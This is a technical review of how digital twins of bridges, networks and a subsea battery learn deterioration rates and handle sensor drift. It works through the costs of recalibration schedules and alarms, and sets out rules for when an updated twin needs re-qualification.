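The counts depend on the networks' diagnoses. Varetti and colleagues treat the most probable state as the true one, citing the networks' high accuracy. They acknowledge that this can lead to poor decisions when the diagnoses are uncertain.

A sensor with a constant error might put the bridge in the wrong damage band, but it would add at most a false jump or two to the counts when the error first appeared. A sensor that keeps drifting could make the twin learn a false deterioration rate. Suppose drift moves the diagnosis of an unchanged bridge up three bands in ten steps. The counts go from 2 jumps in 20 steps to 5 in 30, just as they would if the bridge had worsened, and the twin may recommend unnecessary restrictions. Drift in the other direction could hide real damage and delay a repair.

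Replacing the sensor would correct the diagnosis, but the three false worsenings would stay in the total and raise every later forecast. To remove them, an engineer would need a dated record of each count and the sensors it was based on.

Weather could have a similar effect. The training simulations varied the trains and the damage but not the temperature, and frost can stiffen a concrete bridge considerably, as it did the Z24. Nobody has tested these networks' diagnoses during a hard frost or the thaw after it.

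The table of diagnostic errors offers no protection, because it comes from tests with working sensors and the same simulated physics. Comparing the vibration that the twin predicts for its estimated state with the vibration the sensors record would be a better safeguard. Torzoni and colleagues allowed for this check in their 2023 design but did not use it.

### Paying for a better reading

Varetti and colleagues refer to a related study of the same simulated bridge for the effects of poor observations. In that study, *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference*, Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2025) gave the twin another action, which obtains a more reliable reading for a moderate penalty. This action could represent an inspection, a controlled vibration test or a better sensor. The policy scores actions on how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about the bridge's state, as well as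 on the points they earn.

To represent unreliable diagnoses, the team mixed the twin's error table half and half with random numbers. The bridge collapsed in 72 of 200 simulated histories without the option to buy a better reading, and in none with it. The option also raised the accuracy of the estimated state from 69 to 89 per cent.

In one of the collapses, the twin gradually shifted its estimate to the wrong region of the bridge and put the stiffness loss at 65–75 per cent when it was above 75. It failed to recommend a necessary repair for more than ten steps. The team also tracked how closely the twin's scores for its possible plans matched those of a second twin that was given the true state. This measure showed nothing unusual before the collapse, because the twin assigned high probability to its wrong estimate.

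Further tests, all with the option to buy better readings, included missing data. The team set the middle third of the recordings from some or all of the ten sensors to zero. Losing this part from a few sensors did more harm than losing it from all ten, because the networks had not been trained on a mixture of good and blank signals. An owner might therefore do better to discard a whole recording than to pass a partly broken one to the networks.

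In another test, each damaged region was half the size of those in the training data. The twin found the right region in the example shown but consistently underestimated the damage. Its accuracy fell to 40 per cent over 200 histories, yet only one bridge collapsed. Varetti and colleagues cite this as evidence that such errors have a negligible effect on failures. However, their twin cannot request a better reading, so the result does not show that a twin with that option would be equally safe. They plan to let the twin request inspections and new sensors.

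Torzoni and colleagues also handled the counts differently in 2025. When it is uncertain whether the bridge has worsened, the twin adds a fraction to the count for each possible change, in proportion to that change's probability. This limits the effect of uncertain diagnoses, but a wrong diagnosis with a high probability still counts almost in full. In one simulated history, learning the deterioration rate led the twin to postpone a repair from step 52 to step 74, by which time the estimated damage was one band higher. Postponing saves the owner money if the learned rate is right, but delays a repair the bridge needs if a faulty sensor has made the rate too low.

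### Sudden damage and changing rates

Counting works best for changes that happen often. If sudden severe damage occurs once in 500 steps on average, there is an almost 90% chance that a 60-step history contains no example. The forecast then depends on the probability the engineer assigned at the start. The Hörnefors transition model covers gradual changes of up to two bands and gives larger jumps only a tiny probability, mainly so that an unexpected diagnosis does not make the calculation fail. It could not have learned to predict a fracture like the one at Vänersborg from the uneventful months before it.

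One partial solution is to plan for a deterioration rate worse than the best estimate. *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins* (2024), an earlier study that the method builds on, uses risk measures to account for rare scenarios. In the counting example, the best estimate after 30 steps is 0.17, but there is a 5 per cent chance under the distribution that the true rate is above about 0.29. A cautious owner could compute the policy with 0.29. Varetti and colleagues explain that this does not apply directly to their version, where the bridge can move by one or two bands, because a set of several probabilities has no single worst value. A pessimistic rate also helps only with the kinds of damage that the model includes.

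A separate difficulty is that the twin adjusts slowly to a lasting change in the rate, because its counts give old and new observations equal weight, as Li and colleagues' stress estimate did at Vänersborg. The longer the rate has been steady, the slower the adjustment. Suppose a bridge has worsened at a rate of 0.10 for 200 steps, and heavier trains then double the rate. With the prior counts included, the twin starts from 22 worsenings in 220 steps when the rate changes. After 50 more steps it will have about 32 in 270, which gives an estimated rate of 0.12 when the true rate is 0.20.

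Varetti and colleagues present the method as able to follow changing conditions, but they leave abrupt changes and deterioration rates that vary over time to future work. They suggest a forgetting mechanism, as Li and colleagues did, but it would also discard some of the data on the few times a slowly ageing bridge gets worse.

How much the twin should forget depends on how real bridges age, so simulation cannot answer that question. Researchers could test the other weaknesses in simulation, using the data and code the team has published. For example, they could add a drifting sensor or winter conditions to the simulated bridge and measure how far the learned deterioration rate moves from the true one.

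## When to recalibrate: weighing mismatch cost against cost and delay

The policy for the simulated Hörnefors bridge did not have to determine when engineers should recalibrate the twin. Recalibration may need a load test with closed lanes, a year of clean data and weeks of an engineer's time. But without it, the owner keeps making decisions with a twin that fits the bridge less well each year.

The mismatch cost is the expected loss from decisions based on a twin that no longer matches the bridge. It includes needless inspections, detours for lorries that the bridge could have carried, and damage found too late. If a twin one year out of date leads, on average, to one needless €25,000 inspection every five years, the mismatch cost at that age is €5,000 a year.

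The mismatch cost can be small even when the mismatch is large, because many errors don't affect any decision, as in the building test. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines a similar quantity, the "staleness cost", as the expected loss on the questions users ask an old model. Typical methods for detecting change don't account for which questions users ask.

*Bias-Aware Adjoint Calibration and Optimal Control of Stochastic Multiscale Bioprocess Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on twins of biological production processes, puts this into a formula. For a single parameter it reads

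error in the estimated value of a decision ≈ g × e + ½ × h × e²

where e is the error in the fitted parameter, g is how fast the decision's value changes with that parameter, and h is how fast g itself changes. Nobody knows the true e, so the method uses a random draw in its place. If e grows steadily after each calibration, the first term grows in proportion to the twin's age and the second with the square of its age. The best schedule depends on which term dominates.

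### The cheapest interval

Let K be the cost of one recalibration and T the number of years between recalibrations. In the simplest case, the mismatch cost starts at zero and rises by c each year. Just before the next recalibration it has reached cT a year, so its average over the interval is cT ÷ 2, and

yearly cost = K ÷ T + cT ÷ 2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, −K ÷ T² + c ÷ 2 = 0, which gives

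T = √(2K ÷ c)

In an invented example, each recalibration costs K = €40,000, and the annual cost of mismatch rises by c = €5,000 for every year since the last recalibration. The best interval is then √(2K/c) = 4 years, and recalibration and mismatch together cost an average of €20,000 a year.

| Interval | Recalibration per year | Mismatch cost per year | Total | Total with one year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
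| 1 year | €40,000 | €2,500 | €42,500 | €47,500 |
| 2 years | €20,000 | €5,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 |
| 4 years | €10,000 | €10,000 | €20,000 | €25,000 |
| 8 years | €5,000 | €20,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. When there is no delay, recalibrating twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total by only a quarter. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so misjudging c by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two.

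The formula assumes that the bridge will stay in use indefinitely. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the same two costs over a fixed number of steps and derives an upper bound on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. With the figures above and one step per year, the bound rules out any recalibration if three years or fewer remain. A direct calculation for steadily rising costs gives a stricter limit. If the twin is newly calibrated and the bridge has H years left, one recalibration halfway through saves cH² ÷ 4, which exceeds €40,000 only when H is more than about 5.7 years.

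### Delay between the data and the recalibrated twin

A recalibrated twin is already out of date when it comes into use, because engineers need time to clean the data, refit the model and check the result. Call this recalibration delay d. The data are d years old on the twin's first day of use and T + d years old when the next version replaces it. Their average age is T ÷ 2 + d, so

yearly cost = K ÷ T + cT ÷ 2 + cd

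A one-year delay adds €5,000 to the yearly cost whatever the interval, so the best interval is still 4 years. The Nibelungen Bridge results suggest that calibration needs a full year of data. If so, some delay is unavoidable, because the average reading is already half a year old when the analysis begins.

The result changes if the mismatch cost grows with the square of the data's age. If the cost at age a is qa² per year, its average between ages d and T + d gives

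yearly cost = K ÷ T + q(T² ÷ 3 + Td + d²)

Because the term Td contains both the interval T and the delay d, the best interval now depends on the delay and satisfies K = q(2T³ ÷ 3 + dT²). With q = €937.50, the best interval without delay is again 4 years. A one-year delay shortens it to about 3.6 years, and a two-year delay to about 3.2. Delay adds the most cost at the end of the interval, when the cost is rising fastest, so a shorter interval reduces the added cost.

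With a one-year delay, however, shortening the interval from 4 years to 3.6 saves the owner only about €200 a year. The delay costs about €4,500 a year, so paying for faster analysis would probably achieve more than fine-tuning the schedule.

More frequent updates can do harm when the delay is long. In simulations reported in *Optimal Digital Twinning of Random Systems with Twinning Rate Constraints* (2024), the average cost did not always fall as updates became more frequent. The physical system often changed again during an update, and starting another update before the previous one had finished could make the twin less accurate.

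### A safety limit that overrides the cheapest interval

Some mismatches are unacceptable however cheap they are on average. Suppose that the mismatch grows at a rate r and must never exceed m. It is largest just before a new version comes into use, when the data are T + d years old, so the owner needs

T + d ≤ m ÷ r

If m is 3 per cent, r is 1 per cent a year and d is one year, T can be at most 2 years. The cheapest interval, 4 years, is therefore too long, and shortening it to 2 years raises the yearly cost from €25,000 to €30,000.

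A shorter delay is worth more under such a limit. If the engineers cut the delay to six months, T can be 2.5 years and the yearly cost falls to €24,750. Of the €5,250 saved, €2,500 comes directly from fresher data and the rest from recalibrating less often.

If d is greater than m ÷ r, the recalibrated twin exceeds the limit on its first day of use, and no schedule can fix this. The owner then has to restrict how the twin is used, perhaps keeping it for planning inspections but not for clearing heavy loads. If the owner has only one engineering team, and it must finish each recalibration before starting the next, T cannot be shorter than d, so d can be at most half of m ÷ r, or 1.5 years in the example.

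The calculation also assumes that recalibration removes the whole mismatch. If a model discrepancy of 1 per cent always remains, only 2 per cent is left for growth, and T falls to one year. The calculation assumes that the mismatch grows steadily too, but a new bearing or a cracked member changes the bridge in a day. The owner can schedule a recalibration to follow a planned repair, but needs some kind of alarm to detect an unexpected change.

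### Schedules and alarms compared

In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Digital Twins with Context-Aware, Physics-Guided Deep Learning*, Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025) worked on a twin of a steel truss bridge in Pittsburgh and reviewed ways to decide when a twin should update. A fixed schedule is predictable but wastes effort when nothing has changed. Updates triggered by events save that effort but may miss slow changes. Combining the two makes the system more complex. Some twins adjust their update frequency to conditions, but they often rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds that are hard to tune.

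The best direct comparison comes from outside engineering. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 experiments on models that classify a stream of data, such as network traffic or loan applications. In the synthetic version, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes halfway through 10,000 steps. Machine-learning researchers call any such change drift, even when no sensor is at fault. Each model could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Each retraining took time, and the old model stayed in use until it finished.

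Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two kinds of alarm. One went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other, a standard method called ADWIN, went off when recent errors differed significantly from earlier ones. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the schedule gave higher accuracy after both abrupt and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on the synthetic data. The alarms did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

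The error threshold failed because it used up most of its retraining budget before the change. The normal error rate was 23.8 per cent and the threshold 27 per cent, close enough for random variation to trigger retraining. ADWIN, by contrast, did not detect gradual change. No retraining could start while another was under way, so when the delay was longer than the scheduled interval, only half the budgeted retrainings could take place.

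A bridge ages gradually, which favours recalibrating on a schedule. Its conditions also switch repeatedly with the seasons, and recalibrating in response to alarms did better under that kind of switching, but an alarm would first need a weather correction like the one used on KW51.

Dasari also found that the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons for models that adjusted themselves after every step. Those models received the correct answer immediately, whereas a bridge's twin receives the next strain reading but not the bridge's remaining strength.

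An alarm can also correctly detect a change that doesn't harm the model's performance. While choosing datasets, Dasari rejected one on card fraud in which 190 of 428 inputs had shifted significantly, yet the model's performance had not consistently worsened. Retraining in response to those shifts would have cost money for no reliable gain. Regol and colleagues argue that alarms in general trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive, because they don't take its cost into account.

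Regol and colleagues instead forecast how well the present model and a retrained one would perform, and retrain when the expected gain justifies the cost. Their method outperformed existing ones on seven datasets. It learns from the records of earlier models, typically 10 to 20 at most, but a bridge's twin recalibrated every four years would take 36 years to accumulate even ten calibrations.

Such a policy is easier to find where updates are low-cost and frequent. *Toward Efficient Deployment and Synchronization in Digital Twins-Empowered Networks* (2026) treats updating twins in a communication network as a long series of yes-or-no decisions. It minimises the average of two terms, the age of the twin's information and the cost of updates, much as the interval formula does for a bridge.

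### An alarm followed by a test, in simulated metal printing

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, built a drift-triggered system for twins that control a machine. It monitors the gradient of the prediction loss, which shows in what direction and how strongly each new reading would shift the model's parameters if the model were refitted. These shifts normally scatter around an average. The system raises an alarm when they begin to deviate consistently from that average, sometimes before the prediction errors have grown noticeably.

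The system then collects a batch of new data and refits a copy of the model while the old one stays in use. It tests both on further data that was not used to fit either, and replaces the old model only if the copy's errors are significantly smaller. After three failed attempts, it can stop the process and alert a person to help.

In a simulation of a simple system, the system changed abruptly at step 200. The alarm sounded at step 207, but the new model did not take over until step 356. Most of the steps in between were spent collecting data for refitting and testing. The alarm then needed another 700 steps to learn what was normal for the new model. On a bridge with one usable reading a day, these counts would mean about five months with the wrong twin, followed by nearly two years without a working alarm.

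Chen and colleagues also tested the system on a simulated printer that builds metal parts by melting material with a laser. Partway through the print, they gradually changed the properties of the metal. The controller had to keep the depth of the melted pool below a limit, and it exceeded the limit in the following shares of the time:

| Updating of the twin | Time above the depth limit |
|---|---|
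| None | 46% |
| After every step | 18% |
| After an alarm, with a test | 15.5% |

Updating the model at all helped far more than the choice between updating after every step and updating after an alarm. Neither approach came close to the controller's design target of staying within each limit with at least 95 per cent probability. In the simple system with abrupt changes, the best methods that updated after every step generally broke the limits less often than the alarm-based ones, because they didn't wait for a batch of data. But updating after every step made the printer's control unstable, probably because the model overfitted to the latest readings.

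The alarm sounded three times during the print, although the metal had changed only once. Chen and colleagues attribute the repeated alarms partly to conditions that the original training data did not cover. An extra refit costs almost nothing on a printer, but two unnecessary recalibrations on a bridge with K = €40,000 would cost €80,000. The method also assumes that changes are infrequent and don't recur, but a bridge's response changes with the seasons every year.

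### How long an alarm-driven twin stays wrong

In *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), a genuine change in a mobile phone network leaves its digital twin degraded, on average, for no longer than the detection delay plus the resynchronisation time. The twin predicts the effect of a control action before the real network carries it out. When the twin no longer matches the network, an alarm triggers a resynchronisation, which re-estimates the twin's settings and restarts its simulator.

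Let D be the average detection delay, R the resynchronisation time and G the average time between genuine changes. Let α be the largest allowed chance that a false alarm ends a period between resets. Over the long run,

share of time degraded ≤ (D + R + R × α ÷ (1 − α)) ÷ G

The last term in the brackets is the time lost to false alarms. If a bridge changes significantly every ten years, detection and recalibration take a year each, and α = 0.05, the bound is about 21 per cent, which means the twin could be wrong for about two decades in a century.

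Small changes take much longer to detect. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm needed about 69 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation in the mismatch, but only 2.5 for a shift of three standard deviations. If a bridge yields one comparable reading a month, the smaller shift would take almost six years to detect. Drift-triggered updating cost less than the two fixed schedules in the test only when the shift exceeded about 1.5 standard deviations.

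The team also tested the system on a working software version of a phone network. The alarm caught six deliberate changes, each of them one reading after the change began, and the twin was degraded for 16 to 19 per cent of the time. Three other deliberate changes raised no alarm. One came while a resynchronisation was already under way, and in the other two cases the twin's continuous calibration had followed the change. A phone network operator wants the twin to adapt this way, but a bridge owner would want to know about the change because it might be damage.

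The bound applies to separate changes with time between them, but slow corrosion never produces a clear event for the alarm to detect. A bridge owner therefore probably needs both a schedule for corrosion and an alarm for fractures. The schedule would use the longest safe interval, and the alarm could bring the next recalibration forward.

### Choosing a correction when the fault is hidden

An alarm shows that the twin does not match the asset, but recalibration is the right response only if the asset or its model has changed. If a sensor has drifted, refitting the model will make the twin worse. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins*, compared policies for choosing between recalibration and several other corrections when the cause of the mismatch is uncertain.

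The simulated twin has six linked modules, and an error in one spreads to the next. The twin is in one of four hidden states: healthy, with a noisy sensor, with a wrong model of the physical process, or with a drifting sensor. The controller can leave the twin alone, give less weight to either of two sensors, smooth the readings, refit the process model, or subtract an estimated sensor bias. Refitting is the recalibration step, and each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of correcting a wrong model.

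A statistical classifier infers the state from the differences between the twin and the asset. It correctly identifies a drifting sensor 99.6 per cent of the time and a wrong model about 80 per cent of the time. It identifies a noisy sensor only 21 per cent of the time and labels most noisy sensors as healthy, because noise widens the scatter of the readings without moving their average.

Each step earns or loses points. Leaving a healthy twin alone earns 1 point, and needlessly refitting it loses 0.5. When the model is wrong, refitting earns 0.9 and doing nothing loses 1. Najafi and Mirzaei ran each policy 1,000 times for 20 simulated seconds, counting later points slightly less than earlier ones:

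| Policy | Average score | Time in the healthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true state | 99.4 | 99.5% |
| Plans with the probability of each state | 93.9 | 94.0% |
| Learned by trial and error (Q-learning) | 90.5 | 92.1% |
| Learned by trial and error (REINFORCE) | 89.7 | 91.6% |
| Acts when the same fault label comes twice in a row | 81.6 | 87.2% |
| Ranks the actions afresh each time, without planning | 72.9 | 81.2% |
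| Never acts | 66.6 | 52.5% |

The second policy keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it with every new label. Despite the poor classifier, it achieved about 95 per cent of the score possible with full information. That percentage overstates the policy's benefit, because doing nothing already achieves 67 per cent. The policy gained 83 per cent of what full information adds to doing nothing (27.3 of 32.8 points).

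The planning policy did well mainly by holding back from acting. It took the wrong action 8.7 per cent of the time, against 63.7 per cent for the policy that ranks the actions afresh. It led that policy by 21 points, and led the simple rule of waiting for two matching labels by 12.3. Najafi and Mirzaei conclude that planning is worth about four times as much as a perfect classifier, which adds 5.5 points, but they base this on the lead over the weak ranking policy.

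For a bridge, the most important omission is delay. The simulated controller decides every 0.02 seconds, and a correction takes effect at once. Najafi and Mirzaei give equations for actions that take time but did not test them. If a recalibration takes a year, choosing the wrong one also delays the right one by a year. Najafi and Mirzaei also assume fixed error rates for the classifier and a fixed success rate for each correction, though both would probably change as a bridge and its sensors age.

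### Costs that are uncertain, unequal or averaged

All of these rules need a figure for what a wrong twin costs. Regol and colleagues list the ratio of retraining cost to error cost among the problem's main difficulties because it can be hard to specify. Total cost changes little near the minimum of the interval formula, so a moderate error in the mismatch cost does little harm. The error may be much larger if the mismatch cost includes a small chance of collapse, which nobody can estimate closely. If c is wrong by a factor of 100, the interval is wrong by a factor of 10, and the owner pays about five times the minimum.

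The safety limit can be set without estimating the cost of failure, which is a good reason to apply it first. It does require the growth rate r, and a new twin has little history from which to estimate it, so a cautious owner would use a high value. If r might be 1.5 per cent a year instead of 1, the 3 per cent limit allows only two years from data to replacement. With a delay of one year, the interval between recalibrations then falls from two years to one.

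A missed fault can also be far worse than a false alarm. If the model is either healthy or wrong, and only the next step counts, the penalty points in Najafi and Mirzaei's study make refitting the better choice once the probability of a wrong model exceeds 44 per cent. Raising the penalty for leaving a wrong model in use from 1 point to 10 would lower that threshold to 12 per cent. The study's sensitivity tests at most doubled the penalties, so they do not cover a case where a missed fault is many times worse than a false alarm.

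Retuning an alarm threshold to reflect the unequal harm of missed cases and false alarms may not work. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) weighted a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm in enforcement decisions, and reset the decision threshold using the most recent two, three, five or seven time steps. None of these windows closed the performance gap that had appeared in use, and the shortest widened it. When missed cases are weighted so heavily, the best threshold becomes very sensitive to chance variation in a small sample, and a bridge's recent data would usually contain no failures.

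The phone network's twin uses a more cautious rule. It approves an action only if the whole range of predicted outcomes is safe, and it widens that range when recent predictions have been poor. In one set of tests at its loosest setting, it approved 47 per cent of the safe actions and captured about 40 per cent of the possible energy savings. A bridge owner could similarly reduce the twin's estimate of strength by the amount it might have fallen since data were last collected. This margin would grow as the data aged, so the owner would lose some useful capacity each year until the next recalibration.

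Averages can hide serious risks. A mismatch cost of €10,000 a year might mean €10,000 of needless inspections every year, or a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a collapse costing €100 million. The interval formula treats the two as equal, although few road authorities would. The guarantee for the phone network is also an average. With an error budget of 0.1, it allows up to about one unsafe approval in ten decisions over the long run. For an owner who makes 25 major decisions about a bridge in 50 years, that could mean two or three unsafe approvals, which the owner could not accept.

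The average mismatch can meet the limit while the twin exceeds it for years at a time. With the cheapest interval of 4 years, a delay of one year and growth of 1 per cent a year, the mismatch rises from 1 to 5 per cent over each interval. The average equals the 3 per cent limit, but the twin exceeds that limit for the last two years of every four. The owner therefore has to check the mismatch at the end of the interval, in the part of the bridge that is changing fastest, before using the cost formula to choose among the intervals that meet the limit.

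## A subsea battery: which changes to a twin call for new assurance

Every recalibration changes the twin, so the owner has to decide whether the earlier evidence for relying on it still holds. Repeating all the original tests each time would lengthen the recalibration delay, but without any retesting a faulty update could go into use. In *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations*, Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023) proposed a rule for deciding which changes need new tests, using a battery on the seabed as their example.

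The battery drives a safety valve on an oil or gas well. This valve needs power to close, so the battery must hold enough energy to close it if the supply from the surface fails. Engineers can't easily reach the equipment, so they design it to last 25 years or more.

Software called the battery management system controls the charging, evens out the charge between cells and estimates the battery's remaining charge and health. The twin simulates the hardware around this software, including the cells, the charger and the sensors. Engineers connect the software to the simulated battery and check whether it keeps the battery safe. Each test has three groups of inputs:

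P = {p, f, c}

Here p stands for the battery's physical parameters, such as its internal resistance; f for faults, such as a drifting sensor; and c for communication problems, such as lost data. If the simulated battery breaks a safety requirement, the test stops and returns the inputs that caused the failure. If it comes close to breaking one, the next test pushes the inputs further in the same direction. The engineers consider the software's safety demonstrated once it has passed enough tests to satisfy IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. A poor twin can let an existing error in the control software go unnoticed, although it cannot introduce one.

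### DNV's recommended practice

Björklund and colleagues started from DNV's *Qualification and assurance of digital twins* (2020). DNV is a classification society, which checks ships and industrial equipment against technical standards. It developed the practice with the engineering firm TechnipFMC and, according to Digital Twin Hub's *Quality assurance of Digital Twins*, piloted it on ten projects. Qualification here means gathering evidence that a model meets its specification, which states its use, required accuracy and simplifications. Re-qualification means repeating this process after the twin or the asset has changed.

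DNV has since replaced the edition that Björklund and colleagues used with *Assurance of digital twins* (2023), which is 147 pages long, up from 87. It covers the organisation that maintains the twin, the twin's quality, the risk of relying on its information, and its operation and maintenance. Anyone applying the battery study's proposal should check it against this edition. Haugen, one of the study's three authors, works for DNV, so the study is not an outside review of the practice.

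DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* bases both the work processes and the technical requirements on how critical the application is, meaning how much harm a wrong decision could do. A twin that schedules cleaning therefore needs less evidence than one that helps to show a safety valve will close. The twin used for the valve must also meet the relevant safety standards.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, give a way to calculate that harm. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle that requires owners to reduce a risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it gains. The risk of using a model is the sum, over every situation and every output, of

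probability of the situation × probability of that output in that situation × resulting harm

They applied this to a neural network for finding defects in X-ray images of welds. In a test on 246 images, the network passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, and 7 of 45 welds with porosity (gas bubbles in the metal). Their assumed costs imply an average loss of about £49,000 from an unrepaired crack and £9,750 from unrepaired porosity. The network missed porosity five times as often as cracks, but the expected loss per defective weld is about £1,520 for both.

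Di Francesco and colleagues warn that retraining can change which model has the lowest risk. Suppose a retrained network detects four more porous welds but misses two more cracked ones. Its errors on the test images fall from 15 to 13, so an owner who checked only overall accuracy would accept it, even though the loss from missed defects rises from about £166,000 to £224,000.

DNV also assesses the software platforms on which companies build twins. In March 2023 it certified that one platform, Cognite Data Fusion, complied with the practice. Oil IT Journal (2023) asked whether DNV was taking on risk by certifying it. DNV replied that its contract with Cognite governs its liability, and that Cognite's contracts with its clients govern the risks of using the product. A bridge owner who buys a certified platform still has to show that the twin built on it fits the bridge.

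### Which changes need re-qualification

Björklund and colleagues consider three triggers for updating a twin: a deviation between its predictions and the measurements, a change in the hardware, and a change in the control software. They propose the following:

| Trigger | Change | Example | New assurance of the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | New parameter values | Capacity, internal resistance | Not required |
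| Deviation | Fault added to the simulation | Short circuit, sensor drift | Not required |
| Hardware | Direct replacement | Battery cells, cell-balancing board | Not required |
| Hardware | New or extended hardware | Board with active cell balancing | Re-qualify |
| Software | Tuning or refreshing | Estimators of charge and health | Not required |
| Software | New function | Detection of short circuits | Re-qualify |

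The twin needs re-qualification when it has to represent behaviour that the original model did not include. Replacing the cell-balancing board can require this. A passive board drains extra charge from the fuller cells through a bypass, whereas an active one moves it to the emptier cells. If technicians replace a passive board with a similar one, the engineers may only have to change some parameter values. If they install an active board, the twin needs new equations for charge moving between cells, and no earlier test has checked those equations.

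Short circuits appear twice in the table, with different results. If the twin can already simulate a short circuit inside a cell, adding one to a test is routine. If it cannot, a new function for detecting short circuits has nothing to detect in the simulation, so its tests are useless until engineers extend the twin and qualify it again.

The software rows concern assurance of the twin, and a retuned estimator still has to pass its own tests. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) note in *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a DNV report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, that software changes quite commonly have unwanted side effects. The usual check is regression testing, or rerunning earlier tests to see whether the results have changed.

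The table has no row for a deviation that none of the twin's parameters or faults can reproduce, although Björklund and colleagues expect that the ageing models will eventually fail to explain some. By their reasoning, such a deviation should lead to re-qualification, because the battery is doing something the model doesn't include. A calibration routine will still return the best values it can find, so someone has to check whether the remaining mismatch is small enough and whether the new values are physically plausible.

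"Direct replacement" also needs care over 25 years, because the original cells may no longer be on sale and a substitute with the same voltage and capacity may age differently. Changes to a bridge affect its twin to different degrees. A new bearing of the old type may need only a new friction value in the twin, but external steel cables added to a concrete girder carry force along a path that the old model lacks.

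For planned changes, Ocean News' *Troublesome or Trustworthy* suggests updating the component in the twin before replacing the real one, and releasing the new version of the twin during the physical work. The owner can then finish any re-qualification beforehand and avoid a period without a valid twin.

### An online twin and an offline twin

Björklund and colleagues propose running two versions of the twin. The online twin is connected to the working battery system and compares its predictions with the measurements. The offline twin is connected to a copy of the control software, and engineers use it to produce the safety evidence. They can short-circuit the offline twin's cells or corrupt its data without touching the equipment that protects the well.

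When the deviation in the online twin passes a threshold, engineers update the parameters and copy the new values to the offline twin, so that they test any new version of the control software against a simulated battery that resembles the aged one on the seabed. DNV's 2020 edition suggests continuous assurance, but Björklund and colleagues consider updates at intervals or after particular events more suitable for this use. Less frequent updating also makes faults easier to detect with the online twin, because refitting it after every reading can adjust the parameters to match damage and hide the deviation, as refreshing a baseline does.

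Björklund and colleagues deliberately leave the parameter update vague, because the cause of a deviation is often uncertain. The voltage of a simple battery cell under load is

voltage = open-circuit voltage − current × internal resistance

Suppose the twin uses an open-circuit voltage of 3.60 volts and a resistance of 0.010 ohms. At a current of 10 amperes it predicts 3.50 volts, but the sensor reads 3.45. The reading would fit exactly if the resistance had risen to 0.015 ohms, or if the open-circuit voltage had fallen to 3.55 volts because the cell holds less charge than the twin estimates.

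The engineers can test the software without deciding whether the higher resistance or the lower voltage caused the deviation. They can run the tests once with each, and if the software keeps the battery safe in both cases, the true cause does not affect the result. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the twin need not identify the cause of a deviation correctly, provided that it can supply evidence for every potential cause.

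### Why new parameter values may need no new assurance

The same reasoning supports their claim that updating the parameters requires no new assurance. Before the battery goes into service, engineers test the software on simulated batteries with many different capacities, resistances and impurities. These tests are meant to show that the software is safe for every plausible state of the battery. Ageing moves the real battery from one of those states to another, and the evidence already covers both.

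Suppose the engineers tested resistances from one to three times that of a new battery. If the fitted resistance after 12 years is 1.8 times the original, the earlier tests still apply. But 3.4 times is outside the tested range, so the engineers would need new tests and perhaps new evidence that the model still behaves correctly there. The table's "not required" holds only within the tested range. Björklund and colleagues ask developers to document a physically supported range for each uncertain parameter, which makes this check possible.

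The tests cannot cover every combination of parameter values, even within the range. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to simulate at one per second. The search that pushes inputs towards failure uses the time better, but it can miss a small group of unsafe combinations if they are far from any that nearly fail. Markussen and colleagues explain that exhaustive testing of software is usually impossible, so passing every test is not enough evidence of safety. They put more weight on independent barriers, such as a separate safety function with its own sensors that shuts the process down. An update that moves the twin to a combination far from those tested is a good reason to run more tests, even if each value is within its range.

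The claim also covers only the software. This particular battery can close the valve today only if it can deliver enough energy, and no number of tests on other simulated batteries can show whether it can. If engineers used the twin to decide when to replace the battery, an error in the fitted capacity could leave the well with a valve that doesn't close.

### A proposal without a trial

Björklund and colleagues describe their battery as a theoretical case study. They built the table by reasoning, without measurements from a real battery, and did not count how many faulty updates the rule would catch or miss. They planned to evaluate the strategy in a later case study, with documents that record each change to the twin and each simulation run on it.

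No such trial seems to have followed. *8 years with RAMS research in SUBPRO* (Lundteigen and Vatn, 2023) reports that by November 2023 Björklund was working on ways to choose tests and manage the data behind a safety demonstration. *Digitalization of safety using digital twins in engineering and operation* (Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues, 2025), which Lundteigen co-wrote, presents standard formats for exchanging data about safety functions over 20 to 40 years of operation. Records in these formats would help an engineer find out which tests a twin had passed and what had changed since, but the paper does not test the rule for re-qualification.

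The oil company Aker BP used DNV's practice to write verifiable requirements for its suppliers, according to DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggdrasil through an advanced digital twin*. Aker BP wants the twin to help it leave the main platform at its Yggdrasil project unstaffed for two weeks at a time. Production there was planned to begin in mid-2027, so it is too early to tell from this project how well the practice deals with an ageing asset.

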